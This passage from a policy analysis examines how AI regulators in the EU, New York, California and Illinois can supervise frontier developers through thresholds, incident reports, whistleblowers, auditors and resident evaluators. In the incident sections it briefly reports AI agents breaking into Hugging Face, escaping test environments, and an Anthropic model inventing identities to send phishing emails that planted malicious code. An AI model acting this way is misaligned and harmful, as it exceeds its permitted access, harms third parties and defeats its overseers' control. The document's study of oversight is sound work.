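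Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of training compute, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9 percent. The largest model takes between 5 and 50 percent. The researchers ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 percent of the runs.

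| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method's forecast range contains every actual count from 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning regard this as considerable evidence for the forecasts, but they fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the evidence. For 2024 the method gives 23 models above 10²⁵, against an actual 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

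The limited later evidence is consistent with the forecast. The 33 models Epoch AI had counted in mid-2025 were on course for the forecast's 2025 range, and so were the two above 10²⁶. The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, while the forecast implies about 32 new ones over the year. No developer outside the US and China has passed 10²⁶, which suggests that growth so far has come mostly from a small group of companies.

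Epoch AI's forecast starts from investment in the largest training run and gives a similar result, with about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are 10 and 80. Both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, which partly explains why they agree. The database misses some models, particularly smaller ones, so the forecasts are too low. However, any models in the forecasts that developers release only in China inflate the count for a European or American office.

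An office mostly deals with companies, and the number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models because the same few developers release most models. But each company will take more work as it releases more models. The 35-person office from the earlier example could deter about 60 companies. If each model needs its own review, the number of models is what should be compared with that limit. In the median forecast, it passes 60 during 2026 at the EU's threshold and during 2028 at New York's.

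### A fixed threshold or one that moves

A legislature can avoid this growth by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning give the example of a regulator that resets the threshold every three months to a tenth of the largest existing model. Their median forecast for the number of new models above this threshold stays at 14 to 16 a year until 2028.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the 165 models above 10²⁵ in 2028 are a running total, whereas the 15 near the frontier are one year's releases. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ adds about 17 models in 2026, hardly more than the moving one, and about 34 in 2028, a little over twice as many. An office that stops watching models once their developers retire them could manage even the fixed threshold for a few years.

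The moving threshold also exempts many large models. In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six exceed that threshold, and they come from five developers. Any company could have released a new model on the scale of GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra duties. GPT-4 belongs to the generation that EU lawmakers had in mind when they chose a threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023.

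Kumar and Manning point out that whether this is acceptable depends on where the danger comes from. If the main worry is dangers nobody has seen before, the newest and largest models deserve the attention, and a regulator learns little from a developer that repeats what others did two years ago. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger model. Defences may improve in the meantime, but not necessarily as fast as training compute grows.

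A moving threshold is also harder to obey. A developer planning a training run would not know its duties until it knew how much compute its competitors had used, and many of them keep that secret. One very large run could suddenly exempt half the industry from supervision. The office can reduce these problems by announcing the threshold in advance for a fixed period, but it would still rely on compute estimates that are often wrong by a factor of two.

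A third option for the EU is to raise its fixed threshold from time to time, which the Commission can do without a new statute. France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also favour a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their models are risky. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed itself. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would match New York's and, on the estimates Schwab and colleagues use, leave no European developer above it. Allowing rebuttals would spare harmless models, but staff would have to check each rebuttal, and companies with the most to hide would have good reason to submit one.

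A small office would probably do better to leave the legal threshold where it is and update its list for deep reviews as the frontier advances. Every developer above 10²⁵ would still have to notify, keep records and report incidents, so the office could inspect the records of an older or smaller model if it had cause. If the threshold rose instead, the office might have no right to request them. The drawback is that companies further below the frontier must pay for full compliance even though the office will rarely look at them.

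## What can an office learn from company reports and insiders?

An office that wants to know how a developer tested its latest model can send staff to find out or require the developer to report it. A report takes far less of the office's time because the company gathers the information. If a dozen developers each file a risk assessment every quarter, and an official needs a week to read one properly, the 48 assessments take 48 person-weeks a year. That is slightly more than one official's working year, whereas a deep review of a single company takes 66 person-weeks. But the reading grows with the number of companies. With 120 developers, it would take 480 person-weeks a year, over 60 percent of what the 35-person office has for casework.

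Reports raise coverage to 100 percent, since the office hears from every company. They do less to raise q, the chance that a check reveals a violation. An official who reads filings will notice nearly every missing report, some of the weak ones and very few of the false ones.

If the company also has to publish the document, outsiders can do some of the office's reading. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five of the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. This work took none of the AI Office's time. Less than six months later, the office sent formal questions to companies whose summaries were missing.

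### Registration and incident reports in New York and California

New York requires large frontier developers to register through a portal that the state has already opened, according to The Paypers. They must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay assessments, which are charges like those financial regulators levy on the companies they oversee. There are about ten large developers at most, so DIGIT should easily notice if one has not registered.

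DIGIT will then receive incident reports from companies, which describe what has already happened, and quarterly assessments, which describe what the companies think could happen. The assessments matter most for models that the public never sees. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the agents. A safety report published at the model's release would have come after the break-in.

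California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and asks for much the same information, though more slowly and without a register.

| | New York | California | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Registration | Large developers register | None | Developers notify the office of each model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
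| Regular risk reports | Quarterly | Normally quarterly, on risks from internal use | A report on each model, under the code |
| Reports from the public | Yes | Yes | Separate channels for different groups |

A report due within 72 hours may arrive while other companies can still protect themselves, but it will contain less than one due within 15 days. A developer subject to both states' laws must meet New York's 72-hour deadline anyway, so California could get the early report with little extra work for the company. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform their financial regulators already use. According to WRFA, DIGIT is already allowed to share incident reports and assessments with other authorities, and it must publish a yearly summary of the incidents.

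Reports from the public could bring in cases that companies missed or did not disclose, but staff have to read them. If 1,000 reports arrive in a year and each takes two hours to assess, assessing them would take more than one full-time official.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

A request for information lets the office choose its own questions, whereas a reporting duty answers questions that legislators thought of years earlier. Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask for information but could not compel companies to answer. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission explains that the office still prefers to start with informal talks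 and uses its new formal powers when talks are not enough.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because the Commission's Virkkunen said in an interview published on 26 August that it had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date. The Commission confirmed the requests again on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

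Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq apply that number to the copyright questions alone. It is probably the total, because TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports Regnier as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies "in two main areas" (translated).

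The safety questions covered physical and digital protection against theft of a model by people or by AI. The office also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what the company does with their recommendations. It did not ask every developer, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. The office sent the copyright questions to the companies without a training-data summary and to some that had not answered informal requests.

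This was a sensible use of few staff, because ignoring informal letters is already a reason for the office to choose a company. But the Commission did not name the recipients, saying that these were simple requests and that it was still talking with all the companies. It therefore gave up most of the effect that publicity has on other companies, an effect Johnson found to be large in American workplaces.

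Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer will get a second request, and it risks a fine for silence only after that.

On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, and a few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Accounts differ on whether the office sent these requests in the August batch or in October.

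The office sent both companies further questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had happened and which models were responsible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk adds that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

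In early December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The office had gone from sending its first letters to being close to opening an investigation in a little over three months, and all its evidence so far had come from the companies, the press and other bodies.

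### What the incident reports left out

Companies have reported incidents under the reporting duty. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Virkkunen told ECO that these reports did not give her an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

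A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. The UK AI Security Institute came across nineteen cases of unsanctioned action during 122 test runs in July. In the most serious, an Anthropic model invented identities and sent targeted phishing emails to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. An organisation that didn't monitor its network might have missed the incident.

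For the same reason, an office should not treat a large number of reports as a sign of a careless company. The developer with the best monitoring may well report the most. If officials respond by inspecting it more often than its rivals, the whole industry will learn to monitor less closely. The office would do better to give some credit for prompt reports and reserve its harshest treatment for incidents it learns about in other ways.

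Companies may also disagree with the office about what they have to report, because the Act exempts testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that such an escape could also show that the developer failed to assess the risks of its own research. Until a court settles this, a developer can argue that it doesn't have to report a test that went wrong but harmed nobody in the EU.

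### What a false report costs the company

The groups behind the open letter to EU leaders object to the Act's reliance on developers' own declarations. They also want the AI Office to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

Yet a declaration is useful even when nobody checks it immediately. A company that breaks a rule and then files a false report has committed two violations, and the second may be far easier to prove. Experts could argue for years about whether a developer tested its model adequately, but the office can check records to find out whether the developer ran a test it reported. Mondaq notes that the Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Wright, so a false public statement about safety could also lead to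 lawsuits from investors.

Still, the second violation raises the penalty but does little to raise the chance of discovery. At the 5 percent chance of detection from 12 reviews among 120 companies, a fine of ten times the gain is an expected fine of half the gain. A second fine of the same size for the false report would raise the expected fine to the full gain, leaving the company with no financial reason to prefer either breaking the rules or following them.

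Lawyers will also try to reduce the risk of false statements. Mondaq advises companies to review and verify their answers thoroughly before submitting them, but companies can also avoid false statements by being vague. A claim like "We conduct rigorous testing" is almost impossible to disprove. An office learns more by asking when each test was run, who ran it, how many hours it took and what the results were.

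### What Danish taxpayers declared

The best evidence on self-reporting comes from tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of the employees in the sample. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited.

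In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most income to the tax authority, and the taxpayer then confirms or corrects the figures. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on well under 1 percent of this income, but on around 40 percent of income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The true figure for self-reported income may be higher, because auditors can miss cash that left no record.

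Under the same tax authority and the same penalties, people were very honest about income that others also reported and rather dishonest about income that only they reported. An earlier audit or a threatening letter made them declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither affected the income that others also reported, because there was almost no evasion left to prevent. Personal characteristics explained little after the researchers accounted for who reported the income.

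A second report raises both factors in the formula p = c × q to nearly 1. A computer can compare every pair of figures, so coverage does not depend on the number of auditors, and any difference within a pair reveals the violation.

AI developers mostly resemble the self-employed, because they alone report what their tests found, how they secured a model and whether it behaved unexpectedly inside the company. The comparison is imperfect, since a large company has more to lose from a scandal than a self-employed Danish taxpayer and far more people who know the truth. But the tax evidence gives the AI Office no reason to trust unchecked declarations.

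### Who could supply the second report

Several kinds of organisation know something about a developer that the office could compare with the developer's own account.

| Third party | What it could confirm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | How much computing power a developer rented, and when | Some developers train models in their own data centres |
| Business customer | Whether the documentation arrived and matches the model | Sees only the finished product and depends on the supplier |
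| Security or testing firm | What happened during a test | Usually works for the developer, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Victim of an attack | When it happened and what damage it did | May not know which model was responsible |

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to the Danish employer, because they already measure the computing power they rent out in order to bill for it. Neither the AI Act nor New York's law requires them to send those figures to the office. Even if a law did, a cloud provider would have weaker reasons to be accurate. A Danish employer can deduct the wages it pays from its own taxable profit, so it gains nothing by understating them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions in AI developers that rent their computing power, and may not want to cause those developers trouble.

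In the EU, a company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can file a formal complaint if the model's developer breaks its duties under the Act, including those on systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint is not proof by itself, but Mondaq expects that a well-documented one could give the office grounds for a request for information. These customers can best report what they see directly, such as missing documentation. They are unlikely to know whether the developer skipped a safety test, and a small customer may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot replace.

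Security firms that test AI models may also hold records of incidents. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's three break-ins happened during tests with a partner, Irregular, after a configuration error gave the model access to the real internet. In such a case, the office could ask both companies separately for their records and compare them, which would take an official a few days.

Victims have the strongest reason to report incidents, but the EU's complaint channels may not suit them well. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the general complaint form is for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, while the channel for complaints about models is for companies that build on them. If a model attacks a hospital's servers, the hospital may fit neither description, although it can still write to the office. New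 York's public form is simpler because anyone can use it to report a suspected incident.

None of these third parties can see most of what goes on inside a developer. The office has to rely on the developer's staff for a second account if nobody ran a test or a manager left results out of a report.

### Employees as a backstop

Employees often find what regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of the cases that management didn't disclose itself, the press and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible for such frauds, revealed 7 percent, even though it had thousands of staff.

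These shares cover only frauds that someone discovered, so they do not show how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to report it. That likelihood may be low. Of the employees identified by name in the study, 82 percent said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to reveal fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

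Even if each employee is unlikely to report a violation, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number who know about it. If 20 employees know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. That is more than three times the 5 percent from random deep reviews of 120 companies. If better protection raised each person's chance to 2 percent, the total would be 33 percent. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues who share a manager and own shares in the same company probably don't. A company can also limit knowledge of the violation to five people, which would lower the chance to 5 percent if each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it.

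Reporting duties make such secrecy harder. Someone has to draft each quarterly assessment, others have to supply the test results, and a lawyer has to approve the document. Each of them can see if the final version is false.

The AI Office's whistleblower channel covers general-purpose models as well as AI systems. The AI Act also extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. Employers may not dismiss or demote them for reporting, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. But the directive works through member states' national laws, and most of the people who build the leading models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but would probably have to rely on American law for protection.

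California's SB 53 protects such an engineer only in some cases. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most of a developer's staff. Covered employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Other Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but a programmer outside the safety team who warns of a dangerous but legal practice may have no protection.

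Neither the EU nor California pays AI whistleblowers a reward. An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover legal fees, but that is little compensation for giving up a very well-paid job and perhaps valuable shares. A reward on the American healthcare model would need large fines to fund it and would attract weak tips along with good ones.

Even a few good tips could save a small office a great deal of work. An official with a tip can ask a developer for the results of a particular test in a particular week, instead of asking how it tests its models and searching hundreds of pages for whatever might be missing. If a tip reduces a review from 66 person-weeks to ten, the office can follow up six tips in the time one random review would have taken, and it will probably find more problems.

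## Can outside auditors stand in for government inspectors?

A small office may have nobody free with the right skills to follow up a tip, but it may be able to use outside experts. The law can require companies to hire auditors, the state can choose or fund independent evaluators, or a *resident evaluator* can work inside the company. Resident evaluators are normally government examiners, but the AI developer Anthropic has invited private ones from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

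| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company (Illinois, from 2028) | The company | The company | Records showing whether the company obeyed the law and its own safety framework | The company; the public gets a summary |
| Evaluator backed by the state (New York's research centre) | The state | The state and private donors | The developers' safety frameworks | The regulator |
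| Government resident (US nuclear plants) | The regulator | The operators, through fees to the regulator | Almost everything on the site | The regulator |
| Resident invited by the company (METR at Anthropic) | The company | The evaluator's donors | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, with exceptions | The company, and the public after redactions |

An auditor at every company would raise coverage to 100 percent without adding office staff. But the number of violators caught also depends on q, the share of violations that a review reveals, and q can be very low when the reviewer needs the company's goodwill.

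### Auditors who need the client

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its most polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated a fifth of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

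Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. According to independent measurements, 59 percent did. The audits therefore revealed at most 7 of every 59 violations, so q is at most about 12 percent. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which suggests that they made the figures up rather than measured poorly.

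Under the new terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If the improvement was the same for particulates, q rose to about 82 percent. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement came from the terms rather than from differences in the auditors' honesty.

Pollution at the plants with the new terms fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the middle of the range past 8 percent of the others. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it knew how much they really polluted.

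Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. Rechecking auditors' work is probably the easiest change for an AI office to copy. If auditors spent 66 person-weeks a year on each of ten developers, repeating a fifth of their work would take 132 person-weeks, or three officials. The office would need 15 officials to do all ten audits itself.

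Officials can only recheck an auditor's findings if they can measure the same thing again. For example, an official can rerun a safety test on a stored copy of the model and compare the scores. But if the auditor judged that a company's precautions were "reasonable", the official may disagree even when both are honest.

### What went wrong at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft are safe, and it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. One reason is that this saves staff and money. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

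About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that its new 737 MAX met the safety rules. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

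Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

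The FAA has relied on delegation for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation has a better record than these crashes suggest. But with 33 company employees to each official, the agency depended on Boeing to point out what had changed. An AI office that relied on auditors would have the same problem if nobody on its staff could question them. It could delegate routine testing and examine a system itself if the design changes late or a failure could kill many people.

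### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs its own inspectors. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. With more than 50 sites, this requires more than 100 people. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit.

Resident inspectors have much the same access as the plant's employees, and the operator must not let anyone announce that an inspector is on the way. The commission moves residents to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Operators pay for nearly all of this through fees, but the money goes to the government, which decides who inspects which plant. Gujarat's central pool similarly separated payment from the choice of auditor.

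Resident inspectors still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant.

Most of what can go wrong at a nuclear plant is on the site. An AI developer's work is spread across data centres and the laptops of staff in several cities, so a resident inspector at an AI company would need accounts on its systems more than a desk in its building. The NRC can also shut down a plant whose operator turns an inspector away, a power that most AI regulators lack.

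### What Illinois and New York have chosen

Illinois will have large AI developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, though with more safeguards. Each large frontier developer must retain an independent third party for a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the state's AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and on screening for conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

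Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That should stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor will still have an interest in being hired again next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

The small size of the AI market may make this worse. If five firms shared the audits of ten large developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from these audits. The developer also has to publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of getting the report, so outsiders will find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

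The audits also measure companies against their own commitments, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits' purpose as confirming that developers comply with their own standards. But an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a promised test took place, which an official cannot do from the published framework alone.

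The weakest part of Illinois's system is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. The state could fix this by collecting the fees itself and assigning each developer an auditor at random from an approved list. That would probably require changing the law, which makes developers responsible for hiring their auditors. Rechecking a sample of each auditor's work would be easier and might require only a few officials and access to the auditors' files.

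New York's legislature first passed a similar audit duty, but negotiators removed it from the RAISE Act after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The state is instead backing its own evaluator, the research centre at Binghamton University that will help review developers' safety frameworks. Developers don't choose or pay the centre, so it can criticise them without losing a client.

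If the centre spent all of its $55 million over ten years on salaries of $150,000 a year, it could employ about 36 people, which would be plenty for ten developers. But part of the money will presumably go on buildings and computers. The centre will also start from documents that developers write about themselves. Good reviewers can spot a vague or inconsistent framework, but without internal records they can't tell whether the developer follows it.

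### Evaluators by law or by invitation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories, and in November he included them in an outline for legislation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The White House has an agreement with leading AI companies that includes independent evaluation. President Trump calls the agreement "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

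For now, outside evaluators depend on companies to give them access. Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute the redactions publicly but may not reveal what they cover.

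Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The terms have changed quickly, which shows how much control the company has over them. People with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. Anthropic announced METR's new terms on 15 October. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section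 in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had agreed to this review earlier, under terms that still allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions.

Companies have reason to protect their secrets, because an evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models could be very useful to another, and attackers have already targeted METR. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Reuters also reports that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can be what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property.

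Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. A basic difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

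### What METR found at Anthropic

In its largest published assessment of Anthropic, METR worked on these terms to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That speedup matters because models might gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks on a single question, less than half the time for a deep review in the earlier examples.

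METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

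METR also checked Anthropic's public claims. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below double and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

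METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

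The public report said the speed-up was below two, which matched the company's central estimate. It left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. An official who had only the public report could not have noticed these omissions, because finding them required access to both versions.

But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing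 the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a road map and make the risk worse.

McCandlish makes a good argument against publication, but it does not apply to a regulator that can keep secrets. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers, so it may be able to obtain the evidence that the public cannot see, if it bears on a duty under the AI Act. METR says it already gives the office technical assistance. An evaluator and the office could do more together than either can alone, because the evaluator can identify which records matter and the office can compel a company to produce them.

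### What depends on the company's consent

METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it is harder to judge work that an evaluator never gets to do. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and a resident inspector with legal powers could have continued the check.

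Evaluators also have reason to be careful about what they write. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were concerned that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and according to Reuters, they told readers that this concern had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

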